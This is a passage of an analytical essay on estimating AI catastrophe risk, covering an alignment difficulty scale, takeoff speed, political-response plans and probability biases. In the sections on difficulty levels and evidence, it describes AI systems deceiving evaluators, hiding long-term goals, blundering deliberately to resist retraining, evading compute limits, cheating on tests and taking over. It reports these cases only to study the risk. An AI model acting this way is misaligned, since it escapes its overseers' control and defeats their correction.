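The scale is ordinal, so level 6 is harder than level 3 but not necessarily twice as hard. Martin thinks there are big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. A follow-up article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), describes what failure would look like in three groups of levels.

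At levels 1 to 3, systems fail without deceiving anyone. They learn a goal that is close to the intended one, or exploit a loophole in it. The follow-up gives the example of an automated research program that tried to get around limits on its computing resources and download unauthorised software. Its objective rewarded finished research and didn't mention those limits. The program did this despite the risk of detection, and its developers noticed. Ordinary debugging, incident reports and regulation suit problems like this, unless progress is too fast for them.

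At levels 4 to 7, good behaviour in tests is no longer good evidence of good goals. At level 4 or 5, a system might answer honestly whenever someone can check the answer, but tell people what they want to hear about an economic policy that no human expert can evaluate. At level 6, a system might pursue a hidden long-term goal and behave well for years while it waits for an opportunity. It would tell the truth even about the policy, because somebody would eventually discover a lie. At level 7, a system resists retraining. For example, a chess program with a hidden preference for keeping its pawns might blunder deliberately elsewhere, so that training corrected the blunders and left the preference alone.

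One early experiment shows how hard it can be to assign behaviour to a level. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research told OpenAI's o1-preview model to prioritise a given goal above everything else. In one test, the model reasoned that it should choose the strategy that would get it deployed, then pursue its original goal afterwards. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* treats the long-term goal as more typical of level 6. But supervising the model's reasoning could have caught the deception, which is more typical of level 4. The result is also weak evidence of how difficult alignment is in practice, because the testers set out to provoke this behaviour and left out many of the usual safeguards.

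At levels 8 to 10, capabilities increase suddenly, and alignment methods that have worked for years on weaker systems fail on stronger ones. Developers may get only one attempt at aligning a stronger system, because a misaligned one could resist correction or do irreversible harm.

The definitions are less circular than Anthropic's because a technique can be sufficient without anyone using it. A developer could still cause a disaster at level 2 by collecting human feedback carelessly, and people could remain safe at level 10 by never building the kind of system that is so hard to align. Martin says in a footnote that the scale measures the difficulty of technical alignment and not of existential safety as a whole, and the follow-up treats the use of aligned systems as a separate "deployment problem". The follow-up also doesn't count it as an alignment failure when companies under competitive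 pressure knowingly hand decisions to systems with crude goals, which could happen at any level. The estimator therefore still has to judge how likely a catastrophe is within each level.

Some of Martin's wording still refers to the outcome. His description of level 1 says that scaled-up systems "do not pose significant risks" unless someone trains them badly, and his general definition of alignment difficulty refers to aligning systems well enough to mitigate the risks from unaligned ones. An estimator can keep the outcome out by reading "well enough" as a claim about what aligned systems could do, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

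### Whether the levels overlap

Stephen McAleese, who reviewed the scale, saw it as an improvement on asking people for a single probability of doom, because readers can assign a probability to each level. This only works if each world belongs to exactly one level. If each of nine techniques can be either sufficient or insufficient, there are 512 possible combinations, and only ten of them fit a ranking in which every technique above the lowest sufficient one is also sufficient. Martin assumes such a ranking because his later techniques generally include the earlier ones.

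The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the order. He thinks human feedback selects for deception, as when a robot hand learns to appear to grasp a ball. In his view, Constitutional AI works only in the easiest worlds, RLHF works in slightly harder ones, and simple prompting, which does not select for deception, works in worlds too hard for either. Martin replied that RLHF is better than prompting when alignment is easy, but accepted that it is worse if deception arises by default.

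If Wentworth is right, the levels don't form a ladder, but an estimator can still give every world exactly one level. She can assign each world to the lowest level whose technique is sufficient, or to level 10 if none is. She can no longer assume, however, that risk rises with the level. A world where prompting works and human feedback backfires might be more dangerous than its low level suggests, since developers who rely on human feedback could make their systems worse.

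Even when the order of the levels is fixed, people can place the same story at very different levels. Mateusz Bagiński described a future in which alignment techniques seem to work far beyond human-level AI. Around 2100 it gradually becomes clear that the systems aren't doing what people want, and by then it is too late to withdraw them. Bagiński would put this at level 8 or above. Martin put it at level 2, because the systems would have followed a reasonable approximation of human wishes for a long time and because the harder levels involve faster failures with less warning. But the speed of a failure is a separate question from which technique would have prevented it.

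The disagreement comes partly from the phrase "well enough". Martin allows that a technique might have to work on systems of any intelligence, or only on systems powerful enough to reduce the danger from all the others. In Bagiński's story, the techniques fail on the first reading and might pass on the second. An estimator has to choose a reading and say which systems she means. Martin thought in 2023 that GPT-4 plausibly needed a technique from level 2 or 3, and that its successor might need one from level 5.

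Joseph Bloom objected on a more basic level that the scale describes reality in terms of the solutions that would produce some outcome. He compared it to classifying diseases by how hard they are to cure, which he doubted would help biologists who didn't yet understand them. Martin agreed that the scale was mainly for orientation, and compared Bloom's chart of diseases to a poster in a military triage tent. This defence is probably good enough for a mixture estimate, which works even if the worlds don't reflect underlying causes. But people still have to judge how likely each world is, and that will be difficult if nobody yet understands what makes a technique work.

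### One axis or two

The ten levels combine two quantities: how complex the feedback must be for a system to do a task as intended, and how demanding the tasks are that aligned AI has to perform. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* calls these tasks "high impact tasks", meaning those that substantially reduce the overall risk from AI. They range from better cyber defence to the safe construction of self-replicating nanotechnology.

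McAleese suggested plotting the two quantities on separate axes. The follow-up keeps them on one axis because opinions about them are correlated. People who think complex feedback is necessary also tend to think only very powerful systems could make the world safe. This is because the harder alignment is, the more people have to fear from other developers' unaligned systems, and the more powerful their protection has to be.

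As with Carlsmith's reviewers, agreement between people's opinions doesn't show that the facts are linked. The argument about other developers does suggest a link, though perhaps a weak one. A participant in the discussion of *How difficult is AI Alignment?* calls the balance between attack and defence in future technologies perhaps the most important consideration, and extremely hard to predict. If defence took few resources, modest tasks might be enough even if alignment required complex feedback.

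Using one axis can change the estimate considerably. Suppose that each kind of difficulty has a 50% chance of being high, and that the invented within-world risks are these:

| | Simple feedback is sufficient | Complex feedback is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Modest tasks are sufficient | 2% | 20% |
| Very powerful tasks are needed | 10% | 70% |

If the two difficulties always go together, only the 2% and 70% worlds are possible, and the estimate is 36%. If they match 80% of the time, it falls to 31.8%, and if they are independent, to 25.5%. An estimator who treats a loose correlation as a perfect one overestimates the risk in this table, because the risk is high only when both difficulties are high. If one high difficulty were enough to raise the risk to 60%, so that the table read 2%, 60%, 60% and 70%, perfect correlation would still give 36%, but independence would give 48%.

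Sorting worlds along a single axis can avoid this error. The estimator can sort by feedback alone and average the risk over the tasks within each group. If the difficulties match 80% of the time, the risk is 3.6% where simple feedback is sufficient and 60% where complex feedback is needed, and the average is the correct 31.8%. However, task difficulty still varies within each group and can make the later steps depend on each other, so multiplying their average probabilities could give the wrong risk again. Two axes show this dependence, but with ten levels each they would require a hundred separate risk estimates.

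### A fact about the world or a matter of choice

Alignment difficulty also has to be a property a world can have before developers make their choices. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* argues that it is, because specifying an architecture, a set of tasks, and the training and feedback a system will receive settles, as a matter of logical necessity, whether the system will do the tasks as intended. No later decision can change the answer, though people may not know it in advance.

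Developers can, however, choose the architecture. Constitutional AI might be sufficient for a language model and fail for an equally capable system that learned by deep reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward. According to the follow-up, agents built from several connected language models may be easier to manage than one large model optimised as a whole, because people can see more of how they reach decisions. Developers have already changed approach once since the scale was first discussed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalls that reinforcement learning became much more important, and that it wasn't obvious beforehand that alignment would survive the change. Some early models trained this way cheated on tests or deceived people, but he thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

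An estimator can account for developers' choice of architecture either in the weights she gives to difficulty levels or in the risk she assigns within a level. Suppose that connected agents need a level 3 technique and carry a 2% risk, that single large models need a level 6 technique and carry a 20% risk, and that developers have a 30% chance of choosing large models. If she defines difficulty by the architecture developers actually adopt, level 3 gets a weight of 70% and level 6 a weight of 30%. If she defines it by the easiest workable architecture, level 3 gets all the weight, and the risk there includes the chance that developers choose large models. The total risk is 7.4% either way, and she goes wrong only if she counts the choice in both places or in neither.

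The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the risk depends very strongly on how hard people try. This is compatible with treating difficulty as a fact, because the amount of work alignment needs is distinct from the amount people do. Effort belongs in the within-world risk or in a separate set of world types.

Barak comes close to a division of this kind when he discusses AI systems that help to build their successors. He thinks misalignment will almost certainly either grow or shrink as the systems improve, since it would take a remarkable coincidence for it to stay exactly constant. Neither case is defined in terms of catastrophe, and together they cover nearly everything. But he also thinks making misalignment shrink depends on execution and investment, so which case occurs depends on what developers do. To turn his distinction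 into a measure of difficulty, one would have to ask whether misalignment would shrink given a stated amount of investment, regardless of how much developers actually invest.

AI assistance makes it harder to state how much work alignment requires. If a system aligned with level 4 methods could safely develop level 6 techniques, the difficulty would be 4 under the follow-up's rule, which uses the level needed to align the system that does the research. Two worlds where powerful AI requires the same final technique could therefore have different levels, depending on whether weaker systems can be trusted to find it.

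From level 8 onwards, Martin also assumes that takeoff involves a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes much better at strategy and evades every attempt to align it. He distinguishes this from progress that is merely very fast, during which laboratories could still use AI systems to supervise slightly stronger ones. But alignment might also be impossible in a world where AI improves gradually. Level 10's own definition includes that world, but the sharp left turn assumption would exclude it. Anyone who wants to combine difficulty with takeoff speed would have to remove the assumption first to avoid counting takeoff speed twice.

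## Sorting worlds by takeoff speed and political response

An estimator who removes the sudden jump from the difficulty scale can treat takeoff speed as a separate axis. Speed matters mainly because it determines how much time people have to respond. How they use that time depends on politics, which can also change the speed, since governments and companies may decide to slow down. Researchers have therefore sorted worlds by political response as well as by speed.

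### What people can do with more time

Suppose developers need six months to notice and repair a flaw in a model. If they build a new generation every year, they finish the repair before the next one exists, but if they build one every two months, three more generations will have followed by then, and the flawed model may have helped build them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute notes that each generation shapes the next more strongly as AI systems take over more of the research. It also warns that progress could become too fast for people to measure what new systems can do, assess the risks and test safeguards.

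A fast takeoff also gives developers AI systems that can do safety research quickly. Safety research might keep up with capabilities at any speed if these systems could do all of it, but some of it probably needs human judgment. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster, except for half of the safety work, which people still do at their own pace. A year's progress in capabilities then takes about five weeks, while a year's safety work takes more than six months.

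Laws and treaties are even harder to speed up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think regulators, legal systems and democratic procedures might lag behind a rapid acceleration. They add that political elites could gain a temporary burst of power and use it to capture institutions. A small technical lead could also turn into a very large advantage over every other company or country. Speed can therefore raise the risk of misuse and war as well as AI takeover.

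Having more time isn't safer in every respect. It allows more developers to build dangerous systems, and any international agreement has to last longer.

### The evidence in 2026

The best recent evidence about speed concerns how much AI helps to build better AI. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to monitor its AI development more closely and make its models harder to steal. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold.

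Anthropic then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine that claim over eleven weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

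This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, whose threshold covers only the acceleration that AI causes. The Romanian broadcaster ProTV, in *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, below the threshold. But the same calculation for the two ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.6 times, so Anthropic may already have passed the threshold.

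METR saw test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased ones. The trend became about twice as steep around October 2025, and METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. The 80% figure is much less well supported. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found convincing, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. The speed-up was also found at only one company, and only on tasks that are easy to measure. For the rest of the industry, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting on how much research the laboratories have automated or how many improvements came from AI's own ideas.

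Even if AI has nearly doubled the pace of research, progress could continue at the new pace without accelerating further. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires a strong enough feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then produces better algorithms.

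They measure capability with an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. From past models, they estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. They also assume that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if a 0.065-point gain raises research effort by more than 1%, or about 15% per full point.

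Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. As of February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between then and Claude Opus 4.8, and in 2026 Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

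Both numbers are uncertain. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is growing. Gains of 2% per point over the first eight points and 17% per point over the last eight would also multiply productivity by about four, and 17% is above the threshold. The threshold depends on how fast research effort has grown. If effort had only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 10%, but if effort has grown faster than they assume, the threshold is higher. OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months is some evidence that it has.

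Other limits could slow the loop. New algorithms may need more computing power to test and use, and useful data may run short. AI may also improve quickly at problems whose answers computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, while remaining weak at choosing what to research. Even an acceleration that sustains itself for a while may stop when it reaches one of these limits.

How this evidence affects the weight of fast worlds depends on what "fast" means. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, describes a takeoff as discontinuous if a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to artificial superintelligence in less than a month. A doubling of the pace over a year is weak evidence about whether that will happen. It is better evidence for a takeoff that is fast in a looser sense, such as ten years of progress at the old rate taking place in three.

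### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts worlds by how much political will there is to prevent AI takeover. Plan A requires strong international cooperation, which allows ten years of safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and uses it to work on misalignment. Under Plan D, the company's leaders give the problem little support, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

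These are suitable world types because the amount of political will doesn't determine whether a takeover happens. According to an AI-generated abstract of the post, the risk of takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. The abstract doesn't include the risks for the other three plans or the weights of any of the five, so readers can't calculate a mixture estimate from it.

The two figures still limit the total. If Plan E had a weight of 20%, the total would be at least 20.6%, even if every other plan were as safe as Plan A. If Plan A had a weight of 20%, the total would be at most 61.4%, even if every other plan were as dangerous as Plan E. Moving ten points of weight from Plan E to Plan A lowers the total by 6.8 points.

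Each risk is an average over everything the plan leaves open, including how hard alignment is, and the mix of worlds may differ between plans. If governments agreed to Plan A only after a frightening failure had convinced them that alignment was hard, the 7% would apply to unusually difficult worlds, and the gap between the two plans would understate how much cooperation helps. If governments cooperated more readily when the problem looked manageable, the gap would overstate the benefit.

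Choosing a weight for Plan A is also difficult. *Introducing Plan A* describes a detailed 2026 proposal of the same name, in which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all the existing ones, so that neither would have to trust the other. The proposal's supporters think China might agree because it believes it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Such an agreement would work only if both governments accepted it, found the chips and kept to the terms for years. Estimating its probability may require a premise chain, with all the problems of dependence that the mixture was supposed to reduce.

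Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that he ranked second among 413 entries for accuracy in forecasting AI in 2025. This is a reason to take his views on near-term progress seriously, but it is weaker support for his views on the risk of takeover under each plan, because nothing comparable has happened.

### Plan C in the AI 2040 roadmap

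The AI 2040 roadmap, a rough draft from 2026, sets out what a responsible company should do in a Plan C world. According to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, it assumes that the company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months and that its managers will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But it also assumes that they lean towards continuing, and will accept a large chance of takeover to improve their chances of winning. The roadmap nevertheless calls misaligned AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan.

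The most likely of several outcomes can have a probability of 40% or less, so this judgment doesn't imply a probability above 50%. It also can't simply fill the gap in Greenblatt's numbers, because his Plan C has a narrower range of lead times.

The roadmap describes what a company ought to do with its lead, but its writers expect what happens in practice to be much less reasonable. A company could waste the same lead, so an estimator who defines Plan C worlds by the lead alone has to count such companies in the within-world risk, as with careless developers in easy worlds.

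Lead time and takeoff speed are separate variables. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its rival, and each speeds up only when its own AI reaches a certain level. The rival goes through the same stages six months later, however fast the takeoff is, so the leader can pause for up to six months without being overtaken. But if AI research has become ten times faster by then, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old rate. With the same lead, a fast takeoff gives people no more time to work on safety than a slow one, but it makes the leader far more powerful.

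### Scenarios without probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations, in *The future of AI* (2025), combines two axes, takeoff speed and centralisation. Either AI research by AI systems leads to rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off, and either a single actor dominates development or several compete. These axes resemble Carlsmith's distinction between a fast takeoff and a concentrated one. The Centre describes five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and gives each two endings.

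The Centre considered assigning a likelihood to each possibility but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about all of them and the decisions that could lead to each.

Adding weights afterwards wouldn't produce a valid mixture estimate, because the scenarios don't form a partition. The Centre started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the others. It looked at all 512 combinations of answers and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it left out worlds where powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre didn't think such worlds were unlikely, but considered misuse more useful for policymakers to study. If the remaining scenarios' weights had to add up to 100%, they would include weight that belongs to these safer worlds,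 and the risk estimate would probably be too high.

The endings are also unsuitable as world types, because they include the outcome being estimated. Take-off ends in either "The cognitive revolution", where people become prosperous but gradually lose influence, or "Loss of control", where misaligned systems seize power.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses six uncertainties instead of two axes. The office says that its scenarios are not predictions and that the future may contain elements of all of them. Because the scenarios overlap, their risks can't be added up, though the overlap is acceptable for testing policies.

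The Centre also tried to choose causally independent questions. It left out discontinuous takeoff because it considered this an upstream factor that mostly increases the chance of misalignment. That choice makes sense for producing varied scenarios, but upstream factors are often the most useful to include in a mixture estimate because they can affect several later steps at once.

### Crossing difficulty with speed

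Combining two axes brings back the problem of dependence. In an invented example, alignment has a 30% chance of being hard and takeoff has a 40% chance of being fast. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. If they tend to occur together, it is higher and could be 20%.

| World type | Within-world risk | Weight if independent | Weight × risk | Weight if correlated | Weight × risk |
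|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, fast | 70% | 12% | 8.40% | 20% | 14.00% |
| Hard, slow | 30% | 18% | 5.40% | 10% | 3.00% |
| Easy, fast | 10% | 28% | 2.80% | 20% | 2.00% |
| Easy, slow | 2% | 42% | 0.84% | 50% | 1.00% |
| Total | | 100% | 17.44% | 100% | 20.00% |

The estimate rises from 17.4% to 20.0%, although neither hard alignment nor fast takeoff has become more likely. Setting the weights by multiplying the two probabilities, without checking whether hard alignment and fast takeoff are dependent, would repeat the mistake from premise chains.

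A short formula gives the size of the error:

Correct total = total if independent + [P(hard and fast) − P(hard) × P(fast)] × (70% − 30% − 10% + 2%)

The covariance in the square brackets is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. The last set of parentheses gives the added risk when both conditions hold, beyond the sum of their separate effects. A fast takeoff adds 40 points of risk when alignment is hard but only 8 when it is easy, a difference of 32 points. Multiplying 0.08 by 32 gives the extra 2.56 points.

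If speed added 8 points in both cases, the risk in the hard, fast world would be 38%, and the correlation would not affect the total. Correlation between the axes changes the total risk only when the effect of one axis depends on the other.

Depending on the correlation, the formula gives a total between 13.6%, if no hard world is fast, and 23.2%, if every hard world is fast.

To avoid assuming independence, the estimator can ask how likely a fast takeoff is if alignment is hard, and how likely it is if alignment is easy. In the correlated case, the probabilities are 67% and 29%. They are conditional, like those in a premise chain, but each depends on only one supposition.

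### Why hard alignment and fast takeoff might go together

Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed could have a common cause. If a small change in how AI learns can produce a large jump in ability, a fast takeoff is more likely, and alignment is harder for the reason given at the top levels of the difficulty scale.

The estimator has to keep this separate from the harm that speed does by itself. A fast takeoff leaves less time for safety work even if alignment is no harder than in a slow one, and the table already gives the fast worlds higher risks for that reason. The Centre's claim that discontinuous takeoff makes misalignment more likely could refer to either effect. If the estimator also raised the weight of the hard, fast world because people in it have less time, she would count the lack of time twice.

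The opposite correlation is also plausible. If alignment is easy, companies can soon trust AI systems to do research with little supervision, which speeds up takeoff. If it is hard, the systems may cheat or hide mistakes, so people will have to check more of their work. Visible failures could also lead governments to restrict development. Politics can slow AI down. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, though the report doesn't suggest that fear of misalignment was the reason.

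If these effects were stronger, the probability of a hard, fast world might be only 6%. With the other numbers unchanged, the estimate would be 15.5%.

The available evidence doesn't show which direction the correlation runs. In this example, though, that uncertainty matters less than it might seem. The increase from 15.5% to 20.0% is about the same as the increase from raising the probability of hard alignment from 30% to 41% while assuming independence. An estimator who is very unsure how hard alignment is may do better to spend her time on that question.

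### Adding political response

Political response can be a third axis, but adding it changes what the existing risks mean. So far, the 30% risk in the hard, slow world and the 70% risk in the hard, fast world have each been averages over strong and weak responses. They could have come from these invented numbers:

| World type | Chance of a strong response | Risk with a strong response | Risk with a weak response | Average risk |
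|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, slow | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Hard, fast | 20% | 30% | 80% | 70% |

Part of the 40-point gap exists because a fast takeoff makes a strong political response less likely. If a strong response were as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, the average risk in the fast world would be 15 points lower, at 55%. If the estimator adds political response as an axis, she has to replace the two averages with the four separate risks. If she gave weak responses more weight in fast worlds but kept 70% as the risk of a fast takeoff with a weak response, her estimates would be inconsistent with each other.

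Assuming that political response and takeoff speed are independent would be especially hard to defend with Greenblatt's plans, because Plan A includes a slow takeoff by definition. If Plan A had a 10% chance and a fast takeoff a 40% chance, multiplying them would give a 4% weight to worlds with both, which the definition rules out.

The number of worlds also grows quickly. Three levels of difficulty, two speeds and five plans make 30 combinations, which require estimates of 30 risks and 29 weights. The ten-level difficulty scale would give 100 combinations and 199 numbers to estimate. Treating the axes as independent would reduce the 29 weights to seven but leave all 30 risks to estimate.

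A safer way to save work is to merge worlds with similar risks. In the two-by-two example, the estimator could combine the two easy worlds and give them a single average risk. If her estimate of how often takeoff is fast in easy worlds were off by ten percentage points, her total would change by less than 0.6 points. The same error for hard worlds would change it by 1.2 points, even though hard worlds have less than half the weight.

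Leaving worlds out because they seem unlikely is riskier. A world with a weight of 3% and a risk of 70% adds 2.1 percentage points to the total risk, more than twice as much as the easy, slow world adds in the correlated case with a weight of 50%. The estimator therefore has to check a combination's weight multiplied by its risk before dropping it.

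## Assigning and revising the probabilities of worlds

The weights of the worlds are judgments, and two people who have read the same research may choose very different weights. Psychology experiments show that judgments like these depend partly on how the question divides up the possibilities.

### Four opinions about difficulty

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* illustrates the range of opinion with a graph of four curves over the ten difficulty levels. One curve is highest at the easy end but leaves some probability that alignment is extremely hard. Another is spread more widely, a third is concentrated at the hard end, and the last has two peaks. The curves are sketches of typical views and don't come from a survey. The weights in this table are invented to match the curves' shapes, and the estimates use the within-world risks from the earlier example (0.2%, 10% and 64.8%).

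| Curve | Whose views it represents | Easy | Intermediate | Hard | Mixture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy | Many AI laboratories, going by their public statements | 70% | 20% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Spread out | Some laboratories, many safety and evaluation organisations | 30% | 45% | 25% | 20.8% |
| Mostly hard | Pessimists, such as many supporters of a pause in AI development | 5% | 25% | 70% | 47.9% |
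| Two peaks | Some alignment researchers | 50% | 10% | 40% | 27.0% |

Changing the weights alone changes the estimate more than fivefold. In practice the gap between estimates would probably be wider, because people who think alignment is hard also tend to be pessimistic about what happens in hard worlds.

The risk estimate depends on the whole curve, not just its middle. Someone certain that the world is intermediate gets an estimate of 10%, while someone evenly split between easy and hard gets 32.5%, even though both might give "medium" as their best single guess at the difficulty.

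The article describes the curves on its graph both as the probability that each technique will be sufficient and as a probability distribution over the levels. These are different quantities if the harder techniques include the easier ones. Suppose the level 3 technique has a 40% chance of being sufficient and the level 7 technique has an 80% chance. The 80% includes the worlds where level 3 was already enough, so the combined weight of levels 4 to 7 is the difference, 40%.

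### Possibilities left off the list

An estimator who names a few worlds and puts everything else under "other" needs to judge how probable "other" is. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people make this kind of judgment. They showed college students a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a branch for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw versions with three of the six branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

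*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that the 93 students who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "other" and 39% to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined. When those three branches were missing, "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but the 29 students who saw that version gave it 14%. They spread most of the missing share over the remaining branches, so the battery got 43% instead of 26%.

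Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake, giving "other" 21.5% when it should have had 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the way to the right answer and the students only 16%, though the two groups of mechanics had just 13 and 16 people. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

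The effect on a mixture estimate could be large. Suppose an estimator describes only the easy and intermediate worlds and leaves the hard one, which deserves a weight of 20%, to "other". If she moved only 16% of the way to the correct weight, as the students did, she would give it 3.2%. With the rest split evenly between the other two worlds, her estimate of catastrophe risk would be 7.0% instead of 17.0%.

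The easy, intermediate and hard worlds cover the whole range of difficulty, so they need no "other" category. The ten levels also cover it, with the advantage of distinguishing three kinds of very hard world. An "other" world is needed when people define worlds by particular causes, such as AI systems learning to deceive or a single company taking the lead. The risk within that world is as hard to judge as its weight, because nobody has specified what it contains. If its weight is 10%, it could add anything from zero to ten percentage points to the overall risk estimate.

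### The pull towards equal shares

Longer lists have their own problem. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for every event on the list they are given. They think people typically start by treating the listed events as equally likely and then don't adjust enough for what they know.

Even the wording of a question can affect how many possibilities people consider. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. The questions mean the same thing, but in experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, probability estimates leaned towards one half for the first kind of question and one seventh for the second. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication whose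 plan reviewers approved in advance, broadly supported the finding but concluded that the effect depends more on context than expected.

Suppose an estimator believes that three worlds have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, with the hard world last, but each weight she writes down is 70% her belief and 30% an equal share. She writes 38%, 38% and 24%, which raises her risk estimate from 17.0% to 19.4%. If she then splits the hard world into three kinds and leaves the others whole, there are five worlds, and the three hard ones have a combined equal share of 60%. She now gives them 32% in total, and her estimate rises to 24.2%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

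The ten-level scale is better balanced. It has three levels at the easy end, four in the middle and three at the hard end, so assigning equal probabilities to the levels would give hard worlds 30%, slightly less than the 33% they would get with three worlds. But it would also give 10% to level 10, where alignment is impossible in principle, and an estimator who considers that very unlikely would have to lower that figure a lot.

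*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* seeks to reduce this bias, using a model in which a stated probability is a weighted combination of the person's evidence and a prior belief in equal shares. If that model is right, asking the same question with two different lists can show how strong the pull toward equal shares is. In the example, the hard world's equal share rose 26.7 points, from 33.3% to 60%, and its stated weight rose 8 points. The pull is therefore 8/26.7, or 30%. Subtracting 30% of the equal share from the first answer leaves 14 points, and dividing by 0.7 gives her real belief, 20%. Real answers would be much noisier, but a large difference between the two lists would at least show her that the weights depend on how she drew up the worlds.

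### Detailed stories

Detail can also make a world seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, even though an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension with or without an invasion.

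The invasion was a possible reason for the suspension that the first group may not have thought of. Many accounts of hard worlds also include such reasons. "Alignment is hard, a laboratory discovers a much more efficient algorithm, and governments are too divided to respond" may seem more likely than "alignment is hard" because it explains how things would go wrong.

Three briefly defined worlds contain little detail that could mislead an estimator. The risk is greater with ten levels, each illustrated by its own example, or with several axes combined. An estimator can guard against it by first fixing the weight of "alignment is hard" and then dividing that weight among the more specific versions, so that they can't add up to more than the whole. Seeing the general and specific descriptions together may not be enough. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man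 was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, 58% chose the second.

Business consultants recommend imagining a wider range of futures as a cure for overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent nearly twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts, tested this by having experts imagine scenarios for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy (summarised in Econlib, 2006). Their probabilities added up to about 100% beforehand, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for the Canadian outcomes added up to 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that never happened, which made their forecasts less accurate.

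An estimator can scale her weights back to 100%, but this corrects only the total. Suppose she thinks so long about the hard world that she doubles its weight from 20% to 40% and leaves the other two at 40%. Scaling then gives each world a third, and the estimate rises from 17.0% to 25.0%. A residual "other" world is especially likely to lose weight this way because it has no story to imagine.

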